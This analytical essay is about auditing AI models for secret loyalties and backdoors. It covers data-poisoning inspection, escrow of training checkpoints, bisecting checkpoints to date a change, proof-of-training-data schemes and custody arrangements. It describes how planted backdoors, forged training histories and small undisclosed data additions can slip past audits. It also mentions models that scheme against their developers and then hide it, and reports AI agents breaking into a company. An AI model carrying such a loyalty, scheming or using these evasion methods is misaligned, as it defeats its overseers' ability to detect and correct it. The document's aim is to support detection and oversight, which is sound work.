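Inspecting the training data avoids the problem of reading activations. Lamerton and Roger call it a primary line of defence, but at least 3% of the data in their tests was poisoned. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, the auditor would have to sample about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. A language model could read them all, but if it wrongly flagged 1%, people would have to check about 300 harmless conversations. A dishonest developer could also withhold the worst data from the auditor.

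To check for missing data, the auditor can repeat part of the training by loading one saved checkpoint, training it on the data the developer says came next, and comparing the result with the following checkpoint. If the two differ too much, the developer's account is wrong. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that the auditor can't repeat the whole run because it would take as much computing power as the original, and the developer probably wouldn't reveal its data, weights and settings. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) adds that encrypting the weights wouldn't hide them from the auditor, who has to decrypt them to run the check.

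Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats 50 at random, using about 5% of the original compute. If the attacker tampered with 100 segments, the auditor has a better than 99% chance of picking at least one. If the attacker tampered with only one, the chance is 5%. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints works better for abrupt changes confined to one segment, so the auditor should repeat the segments with the largest unexplained shifts as well as a random selection.

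When an auditor repeats the training, the resulting weights will rarely match the originals exactly, because hardware affects the result even with the same seed. The auditor should repeat short segments on similar machines and allow some tolerance, though a small enough change could go undetected within it. A match also shows only that the declared data and code produced the weights, so the auditor still has to inspect the data.

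The random numbers need checking too. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way for the trainer to commit to a random seed in advance. The developer must also be unable to replace the records and checkpoints later, which is a reason to deposit them with somebody else.

### How much a negative result is worth

Suppose a tip from an employee makes the auditor think there is a 5% chance of an implant, and the audit wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining probability depends on how many implants it would have detected:

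| Implants the audit detects | Probability of an implant after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the audit flags loyal and clean models equally often, so the auditor learns nothing from a negative result. Nobody knows the real detection rate for a secret loyalty whose creator prepared for the audit, but a related contest gives little reason for optimism. Kocher and colleagues report that its auditors examined two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests and three honest ones, and classified only one of the five correctly.

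A negative result is the strongest evidence when the suspected attacker is an outsider who poisoned training data used after the reference checkpoint, because this attacker couldn't adapt the attack to the audit. Even then, it is weaker evidence against a loyalty triggered by a password than against a broad one. If the outsider poisoned the pretraining data, comparing two later checkpoints provides almost no evidence, because both could already have the loyalty.

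A negative result is moderately reassuring about an insider with access to one stage of training if the reference checkpoint predates that stage, the insider couldn't rehearse the auditor's tests, and the repeated training segments match the records. If the audit used only published methods that the insider could run, a negative result mainly rules out a careless attacker.

When the company's leaders are under suspicion and the company chose the reference checkpoint, data and controls, a negative result is almost no evidence against a hidden loyalty. It becomes useful only if the auditor knows that the tested model is the deployed one, got the reference from someone other than the company, and could check the training independently. Even then, it would mostly be evidence against broad or crudely hidden loyalties.

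## Depositing training checkpoints with independent parties

An auditor who suspects a company's own leaders needs a reference checkpoint that the company did not choose. Checkpoint escrow could supply one by having the developer deposit saved checkpoints, or cryptographic commitments to them, with an outside party during training. Nobody at the company can swap in a different reference after learning what the auditor suspects. A series of deposits can also show when a change entered the model, unless it was already there at the first deposit. No developer appears to have done this for a large commercial model, so the evidence comes from proposals and from small tests of individual parts of the scheme.

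### Dating a change

Suppose the developer deposits 65 checkpoints, which divide the training into 64 intervals. The final model favours a company and the first checkpoint doesn't. The auditor tests the middle checkpoint. If it favours the company, the change happened in the first 32 intervals; otherwise, it happened in the last 32. The auditor then tests the middle checkpoint of the remaining half, and repeats this to narrow the search to 16 intervals, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. Six comparisons are enough because $64 = 2^6$. If the training took 90 days, the auditor has to examine the data and access logs of only about a day and a half.

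The search works only if the favouring persists once it appears. Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor often fired without its trigger early in training but hardly ever did later. If the favouring appeared at checkpoints 20 to 30, disappeared, and returned at the end, the middle checkpoint would look clean and the auditor would search the wrong half. Individual comparisons can also be wrong. If each of the six has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 26%.

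Testing every checkpoint avoids both problems and often takes little compute. Testing one flagged company and four similar ones with 200 prompts each takes 1,000 short prompts per checkpoint, or 63,000 for the 63 checkpoints between the first and the last. The six-step search is most useful when opening a deposit is difficult, for example because several custodians must approve it.

### What to save

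The developer should deposit the model at the end of pretraining, before and after each stage of post-training, at regular intervals within each stage, and whenever it puts a version into use, including inside the company. It also needs to record which checkpoint each deposit was trained from, because two deposits made a day apart may come from different branches of the training run. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a proposal from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes developers creating such branches when they notice a problem, fix its cause and restart from an earlier point.

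A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB:

$$10^{12} \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2\ \text{TB}, \qquad 100 \times 2\ \text{TB} = 200\ \text{TB}.$$

A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer one such checkpoint in about 27 minutes. An auditor who wants to repeat part of the training also needs the optimizer state. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes each, these averages add 8 TB per checkpoint, bringing the total for 100 checkpoints to 1,000 TB. To save space, the custodian could require the optimizer state for only ten checkpoints, picked at random after the intervals that follow them have ended. This would reduce the total to 280 TB.

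### Hashes, dates and full deposits

The cheapest deposit is a commitment. The developer keeps the checkpoint and gives the custodian only its hash, the short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The steps are simple:

1. On the day training saves a checkpoint, the developer computes its hash.
2. The developer sends the custodian this hash, the hash of the checkpoint it was trained from, and a hash of the data used in between.
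3. The custodian adds the date, signs the record and publishes it.

Publishing the record prevents either side from quietly replacing it. The publication date proves that the file existed by then, but the file could be older, because a developer could hash something it made the year before.

Hashes of the training data can reveal more than hashes of the weights. Nobody can guess a 2 TB file of weights, but someone who suspects that a certain press release was in the training data could hash it and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each document before hashing prevents this. The developer can also arrange the hashes in a tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To prove later that one batch out of 1,024 belongs to the tree, the developer has to show only that batch and ten hashes. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure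 of neural networks* (2020) uses a hash tree so that a verifier can check the training between two checkpoints without seeing all the data.

With a commitment, the developer can still lose the checkpoint or refuse to produce it. A full deposit removes this risk but gives another party the weights.

| Deposit | What the custodian holds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Signed and dated hashes | The developer deletes or withholds the checkpoint |
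| Encrypted deposit, developer keeps the key | A file it can't read | The developer withholds the key |
| Encrypted deposit, several parties share the key | A file that no single party can read | Too many of the parties collude, or too many refuse |
| Plain deposit | The weights | Anyone who breaks into the custodian can steal them |

An agreement can discourage a developer from withholding files by treating any missing file as a failed audit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that inspectors of nuclear programmes can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. But if a checkpoint were still missing, this rule wouldn't give the auditor a reference to compare against. For the few checkpoints that matter most, such as the one before post-training, an encrypted deposit with a shared key is probably worth the extra effort.

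### Opening a deposit and comparing without releasing weights

Before training begins, the parties should agree on the conditions for opening a deposit, because nobody yet knows whom an audit would embarrass. The conditions could include a court order, a credible tip from an employee, or a vote of the custodians. The parties should also open a few deposits at random every year. Otherwise a suspected insider could infer from any opening that an investigation has started, and nobody would notice a corrupted file until it was needed.

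Opening a deposit doesn't have to mean giving the auditor a copy. An appendix to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes a computing cluster that has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. Until the check begins, the verifier holds only hashes. For an entity comparison, the procedure could go as follows:

1. The developer or the custodians load the suspect and the reference into the cluster.
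2. The cluster recomputes both hashes and stops if either differs from the deposited one.
3. It runs both models on the auditor's prompts and calculates the scores for each candidate entity.
4. It releases the scores in a format that both sides approved beforehand, then erases everything else.

A table of 500 scores at four bytes each is 2 kB, a billionth of the size of a 2 TB checkpoint, so almost nothing about the weights could leak through it. But an auditor who sees a strange result and wants to steer the model or read a dictionary has to ask for another run, and perhaps for a new format.

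The developer must also trust the cluster not to leak the weights, and the auditor must trust it to report true scores. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that machines from different suppliers do the same calculation and check one another's results. A single tampered machine then can't falsify the outcome unnoticed.

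### Tying a checkpoint to the declared training

A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not how the developer made it. A dishonest developer could add a loyalty to an early checkpoint before hashing it, so that comparing it with a later checkpoint would not reveal the loyalty. To catch this, the auditor needs evidence that the declared data and code produced the early checkpoint. The developer could also deposit every checkpoint of a clean model and then deploy a different model. This is easier to catch, because the auditor can check whether the public service gives the same output probabilities as the deposited final model.

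One early scheme designed for this is proof-of-learning. With every checkpoint, the developer saves a list of the data used since the last one and, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* sets out, auxiliary information such as the optimizer state. The verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint, $W_{i-1}$, to the next, $W_i$, and gets its own version, $\hat W_i$. The error is the distance between the two versions, divided by the average distance that training moved the weights:

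$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac12\bigl(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\bigr)}.$$

If both versions moved by 10 units and ended 1 unit apart, the error is 0.1. The verifier accepts errors below an agreed tolerance, so training that included a small undisclosed batch of conversations teaching loyalty could pass the check.

Proof-of-learning has a more basic weakness against a disloyal developer because it was designed for disputes over who trained a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) counts a forgery as dishonest only if it takes less computation than the honest proof did. This fits a thief who wants to claim someone else's model without doing the computation to train it, but a company hiding a loyalty may be willing to use more computation, for example by training the model twice. Later research also found that an attacker can forge proofs by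 choosing a supposedly random starting point close to the desired final weights, or by constructing training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction.

Choi and colleagues proposed a stricter scheme, proof-of-training-data, which is meant to withstand any attacker with a feasible amount of computation. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. To block both forgeries, the scheme sets the starting weights and the order of the data using a hash of the whole dataset and a short number that the developer picks. Changing one character in one document changes the entire order, so the attacker can't design examples for weights it doesn't yet know.

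The verifier then checks whether each checkpoint has seen the data it is supposed to have seen. Models briefly overfit to whatever they have just read. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the measure is

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen documents} - \text{loss on } d.$$

A higher value means the model predicts $d$ better than it predicts comparable new text. Choi and colleagues found that, on average, this value peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document. Testing 1% of the data in each interval was enough to see the pattern, and the new checks used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

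Researchers tried several forgeries on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one, the developer joins the early checkpoints of one run to the later checkpoints of another, which would let it claim that a loyal model's training began cleanly. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints had not memorized the data from before the join. Filling the gap with averages of the two models hid the abrupt change, but the averaged checkpoints had not overfitted to the declared data.

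Secretly adding data was harder to catch. The memory test can't find documents that the verifier doesn't know about. When the experimenters added 5% computer code to one interval, the weights moved unusually far, and repeating that interval confirmed the addition. But a developer who also leaves out some declared data can keep the weights' movement normal. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and can't yet spot inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training and nobody can set the data order in advance.

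This is a major limitation for loyalty audits. Poisoned data made up only 3.125% of Lamerton and Roger's most diluted mix, less than the smallest addition in these experiments, and reinforcement learning is a likely stage for an insider to tamper with. The scheme makes it hard to fabricate an entire training history, but it does much less to stop someone from slipping a few thousand conversations into a real one.

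Hardware could record training as it happens. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype that uses a security chip found in most servers. The chip records a hash of the machine's software at startup, then binds the hashes of the training code and data to the hash of the resulting weights. The prototype handles only fine-tuning, doesn't detect poisoned data, and had not been through an independent security review.

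Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove a statement about its training without revealing the data or the weights. In ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reviews, the developer first commits to the data and weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the committed files, which could in principle include an entity comparison. But proving a training run is much harder than proving that a model produced a single answer, and the work is still at the prototype stage.

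### Proposals for looking at whole training runs

Apollo Research's July 2026 proposal comes closest to an audit of checkpoints. It describes a training-run assessment, in which an outside party examines all of post-training rather than only the finished model. Apollo Research argues that a model that schemes against its developers may reveal this partway through training and then learn to hide it. A model with a hidden loyalty could do the same, although the proposal sets aside uses other than detecting scheming.

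It describes three kinds of access. In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test intermediate checkpoints without seeing any training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for the outsiders, or let them query the checkpoints themselves and follow up on what they find. In data inspections, outsiders also see fine-tuning data, reinforcement-learning tasks and the model's attempts at those tasks. In process reviews, the developer documents what it noticed during training and what it changed in response.

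One suggestion is that the developer and the evaluator find two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and that the developer share only the data from between them. This fits well with dating a change. An auditor who has narrowed down when a loyalty appeared to one of 64 intervals could ask for about 1.6% of the training data, if the intervals are of equal size, and a developer is more likely to agree to that than to a request for all of it. Another suggestion is to practise on old training runs, whose secrets have lost most of their value.

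The assessments can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. But the developer keeps the checkpoints. If its leaders are the suspects, they choose which checkpoints the evaluator sees, and only earlier commitments to those checkpoints would reveal a substitution.

To deal with that problem, one of the example rules in Cankaya's draft would require developers to commit to all checkpoints, and the data used between them, by giving hashes to at least one independent body without revealing the checkpoints or data. The developer keeps the files, and the verifier can demand a random selection for testing in an isolated environment. Devices attached to the data centre's network would also record commitments to everything the computers do, so a false history would have to match the recorded traffic as well as the hashes.

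The system is meant for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China, and is designed to work even if each side's government and companies conspire. It therefore needs guards, inspections and redundant equipment, which Cankaya hopes to keep below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. According to the draft, a hash mismatch may be due to cheating or a random hardware error, so the parties need an agreed procedure for finding out which. Without one, a developer could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction.

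In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an audit can establish. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more private information and makes them less dependent on the company's statements. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

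An audit of whether a company's leaders gave a model a secret loyalty needs level 4, because the suspects control what the auditor sees. Escrow would prevent the company from deceiving the auditor by choosing a reference checkpoint after the fact, but the auditor would still depend on the company for most other evidence.

### What laws and developers' pledges provide

Laws that require documentation don't by themselves preserve an earlier checkpoint for comparison. Aguirre and Millet criticise the EU's AI Act for requiring detailed documentation but relying on the provider's word that it is accurate. Even a truthful description of a training stage can't replace the checkpoint from before that stage. Apollo Research thinks regulation could in principle make training-run assessments mandatory but doesn't expect this to happen in time, so its plan relies on voluntary access.

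AI companies made broader voluntary promises in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. These evaluators would be able to observe training, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". The heads of several AI companies then signed an accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises arguably cover intermediate checkpoints, because an employee who studies training would normally be able to use them, but the accord's more general pledge doesn't necessarily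 cover them.

OpenAI's first agreements, announced on 16 November, include access to training checkpoints. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo Research gets "selected" checkpoints, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, can sample relevant checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. This is progress towards training-run assessments, and it covers reinforcement learning, which proof-of-training-data leaves out.

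The agreements give much weaker protection against a disloyal developer. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can send queries to intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed models, periods and claims. Queries let Apollo compare the checkpoints' answers, and perhaps their output probabilities, but not their activations or weights. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but it agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. The evaluators get access for a few months, whereas a custodian would keep the evidence for a later audit.

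Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls essential. If OpenAI withheld a checkpoint, readers might at least learn that it was missing. Apollo's team will look for attempts by models to subvert their developers' control. None of the planned work is about loyalty to a person or organization, and a model loyal to its developers might never make such an attempt.

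### Theft, cost and trade secrets

Every additional copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Developers are right to worry about this, especially with late checkpoints, which may be nearly as capable as the final model. Commitments avoid the problem entirely, and encrypted deposits avoid most of it if the key and the file are stored separately. The remaining risk is greatest during a comparison, when somebody has to decrypt the weights.

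Storage cost is a weak objection to depositing checkpoints. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing 200 TB would cost $4,000 a month, which is trivial compared with the cost of training such a model. Secure buildings, staff and isolated computers would cost far more. Repeating parts of the training could be the largest expense, since even 1% of a $500 million run would cost $5 million.

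Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Apollo Research distinguishes between information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and secrets that fit into a few sentences, such as an improvement to an algorithm. Limits on how much data can leave the site protect bulk information. But an evaluator can remember a short secret, so companies have to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect those, as they already do with financial auditors. Comparing two checkpoints reveals few short secrets if only scores leave the cluster. Checking that the checkpoints came from the declared training reveals many more, because the verifier needs the code and the data.

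Developers have also used secrecy to argue for control over what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. A person with experience of earlier dealings told Reuters that some of the information needed to judge a model's risks can be what the companies consider crucial secrets. An escrow agreement could avoid some of these disputes by settling in advance which scores the auditor may publish.

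### Who should hold the checkpoints

As custodian, a government agency could keep the checkpoints secret and compel a company to cooperate, but the model's hidden loyalty may be to the government itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the US executive branch has every incentive to look for models loyal to an AI company or a foreign state, but none to look for models loyal to itself. The executive branch also has great influence over developers through purchases, chip export licences and antitrust enforcement. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. A company that depends on a regulator learns to anticipate what the regulator wants, so it could make its model favour the administration without being ordered to.

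This argument is about incentives, and there is no evidence that any administration has obtained a loyal model, but it is still a strong reason not to make an executive agency the only custodian. The think tank proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, either inside the Government Accountability Office or in a new body. It adds that developers might welcome this, because a company pressured to plant a loyalty could truthfully reply that somebody would detect it. Based on the evidence so far, that reply would overstate what audits can do, but a dated series of checkpoints would make tampering riskier.

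Other custodians have conflicts of their own:

| Custodian | Main advantage | Poor choice if the suspected principal is |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Secure facilities and legal powers | The head of government, or the agency's own leaders |
| Body answering to the legislature | Independence from the executive | The party that controls the legislature |
| Evaluator paid by the developer | Technical expertise | The developer or its owners |
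| Institute in another country | Distance from domestic pressure | That country's government |

The third conflict has already arisen. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and Tom's Guide notes that the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

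With split custody, the developer doesn't need to find one custodian whom everybody trusts. Secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, can divide the key to an encrypted checkpoint into five parts so that any three can rebuild it but any two reveal nothing about it. The developer could give one part each to a legislative audit office, an executive agency, a university, a private evaluator and a foreign institute. The developer should keep no veto, since its own leaders may be under suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for verification tools that also serve as enforcement tools. Because verification can itself concentrate information and power, they would require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

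Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance of losing its part of the key to a thief and a 10% chance of refusing a justified request to open the checkpoint. A single custodian holding the whole key would fail at those rates. If there are five custodians who act independently, and any three parts of the key open the checkpoint, the chance that thieves obtain at least three parts is about 0.008%, and the chance that at least three custodians refuse is about 0.9%. But custodians who depend on the same government for funding, contracts or licences will not act independently. If that government is the suspected principal and can influence three of them, it can block the audit, so no government should have such influence over more than two of the five.
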